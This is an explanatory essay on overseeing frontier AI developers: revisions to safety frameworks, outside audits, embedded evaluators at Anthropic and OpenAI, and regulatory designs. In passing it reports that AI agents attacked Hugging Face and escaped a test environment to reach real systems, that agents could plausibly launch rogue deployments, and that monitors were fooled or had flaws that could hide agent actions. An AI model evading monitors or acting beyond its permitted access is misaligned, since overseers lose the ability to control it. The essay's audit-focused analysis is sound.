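| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 |
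| **Total** | **392** | **140** | **134** | **118** |

The strict rate is 64% and the lenient rate is 30%. The lenient rate is the fairer measure of what developers left out entirely, since even a vague summary shows readers where to look. The strict rate is more useful for deciding whether the summary can replace reading both versions, which it clearly can't. The other four pairs are from xAI, which published no account of any of its revisions.

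Some of the unannounced changes are important. Google DeepMind had partly defined one threshold using the example of doubling the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress. It removed the figure and the dates while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. OpenAI had committed to keep enabling research access for outsiders and governments, but reduced this to a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation. Its list of 12 changes did not include this one.

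Zhu also found that 230 of 306 changes to existing commitments, or 75%, weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. This figure makes the frameworks sound worse than they are because it excludes 173 new commitments. Including them lowers the share to about 48%. More troubling, developers failed to clearly announce 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. The same pattern appeared in seven of the eight revisions in the table. Zhu does not conclude that anyone meant to hide the changes, since the people who write the summaries may be more enthusiastic about new measures.

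The study's main weakness is that no second person checked the coding. Anthropic's Claude models helped with the first pass and carried out the reliability checks, even though Anthropic's framework was in the sample. When two other Claude models coded 50 of the commitments, they often disagreed with Zhu about whether a change was fully or partly announced, but agreed with him 94% of the time about whether the developer had mentioned it at all. The lenient rate is therefore the more reliable of the two.

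The easiest remedy is a redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked. Anthropic's redline for version 3.1 showed all five material changes, including two that the company did not clearly announce in its written summaries. Anthropic publishes redlines for most of its revisions but did not publish one for version 3.0, its largest. A redline of a complete rewrite would consist mostly of crossed-out text, so Zhu's other suggestion would be more helpful there: developers should list each material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment.

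### Can a company oversee itself with rules it can rewrite?

A developer can weaken its commitments even if it announces every revision in full. It seems odd to call this oversight if the company can change any rule that becomes inconvenient.

A framework can constrain a company in a narrow sense, because it can give some employees the power to stop others. Anthropic built better filters against biological weapons because its policy required them, and OpenAI paused work on Astra. A researcher who wants more time for safety has a much stronger case if the company has already publicly promised it.

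Some revisions have also improved the rules, or at least made them more honest. Nobody could measure the sixfold buffer, so keeping it would have meant pretending that someone could. Anthropic's original rule required tests at least every three months. After finishing one set three days late, the company extended the interval to six months, saying it had found that the shorter one led to rushed work. That explanation is plausible, but a company that just wanted an easier deadline could have given the same one.

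AI developers can revise their own capability thresholds as their models approach them. Revising safety rules can improve them, as when engineers update building codes after fires and earthquakes, but a company putting up a tower cannot change the code partway through construction. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had crossed the threshold for automating entry-level AI research, though it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy contained no such threshold. The closest equivalent applied to a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. The new version also added a threshold for models in a position to commit serious sabotage.

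Anthropic's reasons for the rewrite went far beyond this threshold, and it kept publishing reports on sabotage risk. The contents page of its *Risk Report* (2026) openly lists later changes to the thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons. So there is no need to assume bad faith. But companies set thresholds to decide in advance what happens when a model gets close to one, and this fails if the company changes the threshold at that point.

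Anthropic should be able to change its rules as it learns from experience, but not to loosen them alone and at once. Its board has to approve changes after consulting the Trust, which is a real check, but the company only has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect. It could instead give 60 days' notice before weakening a commitment, and keep the old rule for any model already in training. Stricter rules could still apply immediately. A developer would occasionally have to follow a bad rule for a few more months, but this seems a fairly small drawback if outsiders can rely on its promises.

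With notice periods, developers would still judge their own models. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic concedes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough.

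## Inspection by outside auditors

A third party that judges a developer's case for safety has to see the evidence, but publishing some of it would help rivals or criminals. The usual solution is an audit, in which an outsider examines the secret material and tells everyone else whether the company's claim holds up. Apollo Research, a London group that studies whether AI models deceive people, argues that an outsider who reports only the conclusion can make a developer's claim more credible without revealing anything sensitive.

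### What an audit needs

Suppose a company claims that it monitors every AI agent it uses internally, and that its staff investigate every serious alarm within an hour. An auditor needs five things to check this:

- A claim or standard that the company could fail. "We take monitoring seriously" is no use, because nothing would count against it.

- Access to evidence that could show the claim to be false, such as a list of running agents and a record of what staff did after each alarm.

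- The competence to recognise misleading evidence. A log with no alarms may mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitor was broken.

- Independence, so that the auditor loses nothing by reporting a failure.

- Freedom to publish the result, and to say what the company kept back.

Anthropic's list of requirements for outside evaluators, summarised in Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, includes the last four but has no equivalent of the first, and there are still few standards to judge an AI company against. METR staff contributed to one, AEF-1, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), but it covers the independence, access and transparency of evaluations rather than how safe a developer has to be.

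The competence of outside auditors is easy to take for granted. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary on the failures of summer 2026, recounts how Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cyber test runs and found three in which a model had reached real systems from an outside company's test environment. The testing company Irregular later traced the incidents its customers had disclosed to a single fault in one of its scenarios. The commentary proposes contracts that let customers find out, months later, whether a newly discovered fault affected their tests.

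An audit of the monitoring claim could examine the code, the model or the whole company. A code reviewer reads the monitoring program and looks for actions it would ignore. A tester gives a model some reason to avoid the monitor and counts how often the monitor catches it. Neither will notice an agent that a researcher started on a spare machine and never connected to the monitor. To find that agent, an auditor has to compare the list of agents with the company's computing records and ask staff how they start agents. The promise about alarms also needs a review of the whole company, because it concerns how staff respond to alarms, including at night.

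Audit methods become rougher as the scope of an audit widens. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, explains in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that moving from a model to a system to several interacting agents adds sources of variation at each step. "It's a mess," she said. A review of a whole company also has to deal with managers, deadlines and people's memories of who approved what.

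### From safety boards to assurance levels

In 2016 Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, argued in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that algorithms needed independent oversight at three points. Reviewers would examine the plans before anyone built or substantially changed an important system, much as officials assess the environmental impact of a new road. Inspectors would monitor the system continuously while people used it. After a serious failure, investigators would work out what had gone wrong. He later called for a National Algorithms Safety Board, modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes.

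The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) cannot force anyone to follow its recommendations, but it says recipients adopt more than 80% of them. This is encouraging for AI auditors without legal powers. However, airliner crashes are public and the NTSB has a legal right to the wreckage, whereas outsiders may never hear about AI agents misbehaving inside a company.

METR has begun to investigate AI accidents roughly as Shneiderman wanted. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that METR had documented the attack on Hugging Face with Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, and was looking into Anthropic's break-ins. METR wants investigators to read transcripts, interview staff and study the training that might have encouraged the behaviour, but it can do this only when the company agrees.

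Outside auditors at the time usually arrived after a product's release and could see only what it did. To address this, *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), by Deborah Raji, Andrew Smart and colleagues, mostly at Google, proposed that companies also audit themselves during development, in five stages. One example was an imaginary photo booth that takes a picture when people smile. Internal auditors would first ask what the booth was for and whom it might harm, then find out who in the company was responsible for each part. They would collect documents about the training data and design choices, and test whether the booth recognised smiles equally well on different people's faces. Finally, they would weigh the remaining risks and decide what the company should do about them.

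Internal auditors can stop a bad product before anyone uses it, but their employer can halt their work. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, led Google's research team on AI ethics. Gebru left in December 2020 after a dispute over a different paper (she says Google fired her, and Google said she had resigned), and Google dismissed Mitchell two months later. Neither case was about an audit, but both probably discouraged other employees whose job was to criticise products.

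Outsiders can sometimes achieve a lot without inside access. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Gebru published the error rates of three companies' face-analysis products. When Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test, Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from about 21% to under 2%, and IBM's from 35% to 17%. Amazon, which the first test had not covered, had an error rate of 31%. This suggests that publicity led to the improvements, although there were too few companies to prove it. The method requires a product that anyone can buy and try, so it wouldn't work for a monitoring system that a company uses only on its own agents.

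Three months after Raji's paper, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* made a wider set of proposals. Brundage and his co-authors thought that companies' ethical principles meant little if nobody could check whether the companies kept to them, so they recommended ten mechanisms for making claims checkable:

| | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| **Institutional** | Third-party audits; exercises in which people attack a system to find its flaws; rewards for reporting bias and safety problems; shared records of incidents |
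| **Software** | Audit trails for important systems; better interpretability; ways to analyse data without revealing it |
| **Hardware** | Secure hardware for machine learning; precise measurement of computing use; more computing power for academics |

Several of these proposals would make outside audits possible. For example, an auditor checking whether staff investigated an alarm needs a record that those staff could not have secretly edited. The hardware proposals matter most for treaties between states.

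The 2026 sequel, *Frontier AI Auditing*, deals with how much a reader should rely on an audit. It grades audits on four AI Assurance Levels. At level 1, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time and trust much of what the company tells them, as the better outside evaluators already do. Level 2 requires more access to internal information, so auditors depend less on the company's word. At level 4, they check continuously, using methods that should work even if the company is trying to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues wanted level 1 to become normal for frontier developers and level 2 to be the next goal for the most advanced ones. Levels 3 and 4 need methods that do not fully exist yet.

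The levels measure the strength of the evidence, so a high level does not mean that a company is safe. A level 4 audit could, for example, establish beyond reasonable doubt that a company's safeguards are very poor.

### Three weeks inside Anthropic

METR had no formal arrangements with developers for some time after its team tested GPT-4. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes informal trials, for which companies gave METR some non-public access and computing credits.

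In early 2026 a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic, playing the part of a misbehaving model and trying to defeat some of the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with only modest effort, but they would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes. METR inferred that it would be very hard for current models to disable or fool the monitors, presumably because they do most of their planning in writing.

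This is reassuring only while monitors can follow what models write, and OpenAI has reported that this is getting harder. A model that could hide its plans would face the same monitors that the researcher got past with modest effort.

METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a similar exercise from 21 July to 11 August. It began the day after the company linked its own agents to the Hugging Face attack. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that the researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

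OpenAI's staff accompanied the two researchers on site and lent them devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report and could redact the broad summary released to the public. The researchers could not independently disclose what it had redacted, though they said they expected more transparency in future.

METR also reviews what companies write about themselves. Anthropic gave it an unredacted copy of a February report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, and METR (2026) published reviews of that version and of a revised one it received on 3 March. METR (2026) was more critical of another February report by Anthropic, on the risks of automating AI research, and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its model's use, and METR criticised the sample size, the wording and the lack of detail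 in the questions. It added that answers to similar surveys had proved unreliable in its own earlier research. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before automating all of it.

A reviewer that Anthropic controlled would probably not have published that. The reviews were slow, though. The review of the February report appeared on 8 May, and METR's review of the same section in the August report appeared on 5 November. Each came more than two months after the report it examined, a long delay given how quickly Brundage and colleagues expect an audit's conclusions to go out of date.

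### Four companies in one report

From 16 February to 16 March 2026, METR assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Because METR examined companies rather than new product releases, it could repeat the assessment at regular intervals.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unedited reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote a public report, which did not require the companies' approval.

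METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. It assesses the agents' means, motive and opportunity, and concludes that they plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make one highly robust against the companies' security. METR expected such deployments to become considerably more robust in the coming months.

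The report came out on 19 May. Less than two months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack was not quite what METR had described, because OpenAI had started the agents itself for a test, but it suggests that METR was not being alarmist.

METR acknowledged that this pilot did little to hold the companies to account. Any of them could have withdrawn before approving the disclosures, and METR would not have mentioned it. The report names four participants, but readers can't tell whether any others withdrew.

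Silent withdrawal could badly distort the results of a larger scheme. Suppose auditors examine 100 companies and find something alarming at 20 of them. If half of those 20 withdraw, the public sees 90 reports, ten of them alarming. The share of companies with alarming findings would then appear to be 11% instead of 20%.

Smaller decisions also reflected METR's need to stay on good terms with the companies. It rarely contested a redaction, tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. Leaving out weak claims is good practice, but the reluctance to compare is harder to defend, because a comparison might have given the worst of the four companies a reason to improve.

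### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow down in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. As Clubic explains, the first step in his plan was for outside evaluators to work inside the companies, and he committed Anthropic to it. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access".

Agreeing on terms took longer. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared the evaluators might leak trade secrets. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on and announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October.

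On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire (which studies the internal workings of models) and Transluce (which builds tools for examining AI systems). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the agreements also support its commitments under the voluntary White House accord. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced many of the terms.

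| | Team and length | What they examine, and with what access | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| **METR at Anthropic** | Six people | The company's risks, incidents and practices, with much the same systems as Anthropic's own risk teams, but no customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture | Findings that Anthropic cannot veto. It can redact narrow categories, and METR can dispute this publicly |
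| **Apollo Research at OpenAI** | Six people for four months | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, using selected models, training data, records and approved staff | Two reports. OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| **METR at OpenAI** | One assessment agreed, a second under discussion | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, using samples of its transcripts, model versions and monitoring records | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
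| **Transluce at OpenAI** | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, using selected models and results | Findings, but no results about models that OpenAI only uses internally |
| **Goodfire at OpenAI** | Interpretability researchers placed with OpenAI's own | Models' internal activity during training | Some general findings. Its main readers are OpenAI's researchers |

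Anthropic also plans two lower tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier will see more and won't need approval, though Anthropic can still redact what they write.

The two companies differ most in who decides what to look at. Anthropic's employees can talk to the METR team much as they would to a colleague, so the team can ask someone else if an answer sounds odd. At OpenAI, each evaluator starts from an agreed scope, and METR can set its own priorities only within one training run. METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour, including internal incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that it had agreed to something smaller.

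Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI was doing this at all, but pointed out that none of the four projects checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. Transluce's second assessment would come closest, since OpenAI intends to show Transluce how test results affect release decisions.

### Talking to approved staff

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, thought the access was far too narrow. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she objected that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read staff messages on Slack.

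Apollo may talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Apollo cannot publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

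Suppose an engineer knows that her team switched off a monitor one weekend to meet a deadline. If she is on the approved list, she can tell Apollo, which must find the gap in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm it. Otherwise, Apollo has to tell OpenAI about her before she can explain what happened, and she may well say nothing.

OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, that nobody has yet set standards for this kind of assessment, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It is also reasonable to require some confirmation, because people pass on rumours and misremember dates. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed not to withhold data from Apollo merely because it was unfavourable. But OpenAI can withhold data for reasons of security, intellectual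 property or technical difficulty, and Apollo may struggle to tell a real difficulty from an excuse.

The argument became more bitter because OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers, apparently, according to Mowshowitz, for sharing information improperly while working with outsiders on safety. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the two organisations that investigated the attack on Hugging Face. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI was now quietly abandoning. Another, Mikita Balesni, said he had watched outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access and wondered why they needed to, since Altman had already promised far more.

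Outsiders cannot tell whether the dismissals were justified. The researchers may have a grievance, and OpenAI may have had a breach to deal with. But the researchers are right about whether the agreements match the promise. Few employees have to work from a list of colleagues they may talk to. The dismissals could also make the remaining staff more guarded with evaluators, even in conversations the rules allow.

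### Can six people audit a frontier laboratory?

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs welcomed the arrangement but argued that researchers with employee-level access also get as much paperwork as an employee, and that a team of six would spend most of its time keeping up with it.

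If understanding a laboratory's daily code changes takes 63 people, six evaluators could follow less than a tenth of the changes, and would have no time left to test a model or interview anyone. More evaluators would help, but the company's own staff will always know its systems better. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, therefore describes outside assessment as a complement to a company's internal safety processes, not a replacement.

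An auditor can prove a company wrong without reading everything. One researcher found several holes in Anthropic's monitoring in three weeks, and a single hole is enough to refute a claim that the monitors catch everything. Small teams are much better at refuting claims than at confirming them. But a company may treat a short list of findings as proof that there was little to find, even if the evaluators ran out of time. Krell suggests checking whether Anthropic adds evaluators as its models become more capable.

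### Who chooses the auditor?

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. METR accepts no payment for this work, according to its *Featured Research*, though companies have given it free access to models. It also raised commitments of around $71 million in six months of 2026, so it can manage without the developers' money. But it still needs their permission, and its account of the four-company report shows that needing permission made it more cautious.

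Accenture's position is more awkward because Anthropic, which named it as its first embedded evaluator, pays it directly for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide mentions an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that nobody should do this job while having other significant business with the laboratory. A similar conflict arose in financial auditing. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and about $27 million for other services to it. Enron collapsed the following year, and Congress then banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

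The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) found that these auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had some of the measurements repeated. False reports that a plant was within the limit fell by about 80%, and these plants polluted less.

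AI companies are harder to audit than factory chimneys because there is no agreed limit to measure them against, and only a handful of organisations could do the work. Assigning auditors at random would therefore mean choosing from a very short list. Paying evaluators from a central fund would still help, because they would no longer depend on the company for their fee, but it would not give them a right of access. The law required the Gujarat factories to accept an audit, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI volunteered for theirs.

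### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside the largest banks, because a bank knows more about its own risks than any outside observer. The company admits the parallel is imperfect.

If bank examiners find a problem, they can send the bank a formal letter listing "matters requiring attention", which its managers have to address. METR can't require Anthropic to fix anything, but it can publish its conclusions. Bank supervision is confidential, so depositors rarely learn what the examiners found.

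Legal powers don't help much unless supervisors use them firmly. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Publishing those warnings might have forced the bank to act, but might also have caused depositors to panic sooner. That danger is the main reason for secrecy in banking, and AI companies have no real equivalent. They have good reason to keep a security flaw secret until they fix it, but much less reason afterward.

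Examiners can also grow too close to the people they examine. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out why its supervisors had missed the risks that led to the financial crisis. He found a culture of excessive deference to the banks, and one person told him they had seen this "capture" set in within three weeks on the job. The METR team at Anthropic works apart from METR's other researchers, even those who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it also leaves the team's six members with fewer outside colleagues who could tell them they are becoming too sympathetic. Regular rotation would reduce the problem, but it would also remove people just as they begin to understand the company.

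Inspection required by law can weaken too. Reuters reported in *US regulators cancel bank exams as Trump rollback gathers pace* (2025) that American regulators had postponed, scaled back or cancelled some bank examinations that year and begun to rely less on formal letters. But the banks had to wait for a change of government to get this lighter treatment, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI could get it by not renewing their agreements.

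## Regulators, licences and legal duties

Only a government can oblige AI companies to accept outside inspection. Altman asked for a new American agency in 2015 but left its powers open. Between 2016 and 2023, lawyers and AI researchers worked out four designs that could fill the gap:

- Under prior approval, a company cannot sell a system until a regulator agrees.

- Under certification, it can sell without a certificate but pays more if the system harms someone.

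- In a regulatory market, it has to hire a private regulator that the state has licensed.

- Under a disclosure rule, it can sell what it likes but must tell the government or the public certain things about it.

### Approval before sale

On 14 February 2016 a Google self-driving car hit a bus in California, and Google's engineers were unsure how much the car was to blame. Andrew Tutt, a lawyer at the US Department of Justice writing in a personal capacity, opened his blog post *An FDA For Algorithms* (2016) with the accident. He thought courts would be too slow to deal with learned systems, because it can be hard to tell whether a harmful decision was a fault or the least bad option. He preferred an agency like the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medicines can be sold in the United States. He set out the full proposal in a law review article, also titled *An FDA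 for Algorithms* (Tutt, 2017).

Tutt sketched five types of software, from programs whose every step people fixed in advance to systems that can repeatedly improve themselves. He suggested exempting most software and regulating only the most opaque, complex and dangerous systems. The developer of such a system would agree with the agency on studies to show that the system met a performance standard. The agency could also approve a system for limited use, such as driving on highways, and punish anyone who marketed it for other roads.

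One of Tutt's sample standards would require a self-driving car to be involved in fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, with 95% confidence. By the same arithmetic as for clean test runs, demonstrating this would take about 265 million miles without a fatal accident. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12 years to cover that distance, and a major software update might mean starting the test again.

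Tutt used the FDA's history to answer the objection that it was too soon to regulate algorithms. In 1937 an American company sold a medicine dissolved in a chemical used as antifreeze, without testing whether the chemical was toxic, and more than 100 people died. The following year, Congress gave the FDA the power to review new drugs before sale. Tutt wanted an agency for algorithms to be set up without waiting for a comparable disaster.

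The comparison with medicines works well for the opacity of AI systems, since doctors have often used drugs that nobody could fully explain. It is weaker for testing, because a drug stays the same after approval, while developers keep changing their models. Some models can also detect that they are being tested, which a drug cannot do.

### A certificate that limits lawsuits

Matthew Scherer, another American lawyer, did not want to give an agency the power to ban products. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Scherer, 2016) proposes a law that would let developers choose whether to have their systems certified as safe. An applicant would first test its system in a closed environment. The rules might forbid testing on networked computers, much as Altman had suggested the year before. The applicant would then give the agency its complete source code and test results, and the agency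 would run its own tests.

A hypothetical company's software sets drug doses in hospitals. Each year there is a 2% chance that a hidden fault injures patients, at a cost of $40 million. In a quarter of such cases, the patients could prove that somebody had been careless.

| | Without a certificate | With a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| **What patients must prove** | That the software caused the injury | That carelessness in designing, making or running it caused the injury |
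| **Who pays** | Any firm in the chain, including the hospital, may have to pay the full amount and then sue the others for their shares | The firms that were careless |
| **If every firm involved is bankrupt** | Patients go without | A fund run by the agency pays what is still owed |
| **Expected cost to the firms each year** | $800,000 | $200,000 |

The certificate is worth up to $600,000 a year to these firms, so they have good reason to apply if it costs less than that. The hospital also has reason to refuse uncertified software, because it could have to pay for a bankrupt developer's mistake. If the hospital altered certified software, a court would work out when it stopped matching the certified version. The hospital would then face the stricter rule, while the developer kept its protection.

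The saving comes partly at the patients' expense, because those injured by certified software would receive nothing in the three cases out of four where nobody was provably careless. Scherer's fund would not help them, because it pays only people who have won a lawsuit.

A company also cannot pay more in damages than it owns. If a company worth $1 billion has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing a $40 billion disaster, the expected harm is $4 million a year, but the expected cost to the company is at most $100,000. Even without a certificate, the company would have only a fortieth of the incentive it should have to prevent the disaster. Scherer accepted that if AI posed a catastrophic risk, an approval process like the FDA's might be necessary.

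### Regulators for hire

Scherer's agency would need experts, and he doubted it could attract them. When a technology is new, the few people who understand it can earn far more in industry. Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and Gillian Hadfield, a law professor at the University of Toronto, proposed to use the market to solve this problem. Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, pointed out that Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $16.5 billion on research and development in 2017, while the US National Science Foundation's entire budget was about $6 billion. Their scheme would work like this for self-driving cars:

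1. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate.

2. It licenses several private regulators, after checking that their methods are likely to achieve the outcome.

3. Every car company must hire one of these regulators, but can switch to another that is cheaper or more efficient.

4. The government measures the results. If the cars under one regulator crash too often, that regulator can lose its licence.

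Officials would then have to watch perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies. The regulators would have a commercial reason to invent better methods, such as software that finds risky driving in the cars' data.

Private regulators would also have a commercial reason to go easy on their customers. Clark and Hadfield examined two disasters that followed when American regulators relied on private checks. From the 1970s, credit rating agencies charged the companies whose bonds they rated, while financial rules relied on those ratings. In 2008 whole classes of investments fell from the top rating to junk almost overnight. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own staff do much of the safety certification of its aircraft, and two 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019. Years earlier, investigators had found that one government inspector responsible for nearly 400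 people doing such work had reviewed the work of only nine.

Clark and Hadfield found medical device regulation more encouraging. Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States accept a single audit by an approved private firm, and officials sit in on some audits to check the auditors. The number of participating manufacturers rose from 222 in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018, though it was too early to say whether the devices were safer.

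*Both eyes open* (2023) uses a game-theory model to suggest that if governments paid private regulators only for catching unsafe behaviour, the policy would backfire, because companies would learn how hard the regulators were looking and adjust. The paper recommends paying regulators by default and withholding the money when they miss something they should have caught.

Regulatory markets are better suited to drones or cars than to frontier AI. Clark and Hadfield conceded that competition would be hard to sustain where only two or three companies build a particular kind of AI. If five developers shared five regulators, each regulator would have one client on average and a strong incentive not to fail it. Governments would also find it harder to compare regulators, because they can count car crashes but not the AI catastrophes that a regulator prevented. Regulatory markets reduce the need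 for public experts but do not remove it. A later version of the proposal, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), stresses that governments need enough technical expertise to judge the results and must be able to make the threat of losing a licence credible.

### Telling the government first

In July 2023, 24 researchers from AI companies, universities and policy institutes suggested that governments start by gathering information about the industry. Their paper, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), argued that regulators who don't understand an industry tend to regulate the wrong things. Governments could encourage or require developers to publish details of their models. They could also send in auditors, make companies report serious accidents and protect employees who disclose dangers.

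Anderljung and colleagues wanted safety standards as well as disclosure, which they thought would not be enough on its own. They considered giving an authority the power to name companies that broke the standards publicly, fine them and, in extreme cases, shut them out of the market. They reserved licences for the highest-risk activities, and thought licensing the models of 2023 might be excessive. For more dangerous models, a licence to release them might not be sufficient, because thieves can steal a model before its release and companies use models internally. Governments might therefore have to license development too, as the United States already does for experimental aircraft.

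An advantage of disclosure is that officials can ask questions before they know what a safe model looks like. But a company can accurately describe a serious danger and carry on, so the effect of disclosure depends on whether customers, investors or legislators respond. The reports could also be useful to criminals or rivals, so Anderljung and colleagues wanted regulators to collect only what they clearly needed and show it to very few people.

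### A pause and a licence

By then, two appeals had brought wide press coverage to AI regulation. In March 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose a moratorium if companies did not agree quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit and oversee. Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories, including Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

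OpenAI had written that it might be important "at some point" to get independent review before training future systems. In March 2023, the open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" quoted this and replied that the point was now. The letter asked for protocols, overseen by outside experts, that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", but it did not name the experts, and no available test could show that a system met that standard. It also asked governments for permanent measures, including new regulators, certification and liability for harm. No leading developer paused, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

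At a US Senate subcommittee hearing on 16 May 2023, Senator John Kennedy asked Altman and the other witnesses what rules they would make. According to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*, Altman wanted an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. He also wanted tests that a model must pass before release, for example on whether it can copy itself and escape, and audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency.

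This proposal was much firmer than Altman's 2015 list, which had no penalties. It combined prior approval, as Tutt had proposed, with outside inspection. GeekWire noted that Altman wanted oversight to focus on the few companies able to train the largest models, including his own. At least four senators from both parties supported a federal AI agency, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, was more cautious, and warned that companies would easily outmanoeuvre an agency without money and scientific expertise. Fortune saw no immediate sign that Congress would write sweeping new rules, and by the autumn of 2026 Congress had not created a licensing agency.

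### What legislators adopted

The European Union acted first. Its AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training data. Developers must also keep technical documentation, unless they release the model under a free and open-source licence and it poses no "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine developers followed a year later.

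SB 1047, a bill by California state senator Scott Wiener, would have covered AI models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have needed a way to shut such a model down and an outside audit every year, and could not have released it if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models only by size and cost, so it might miss smaller systems that were just as dangerous and give the public a false sense of security.

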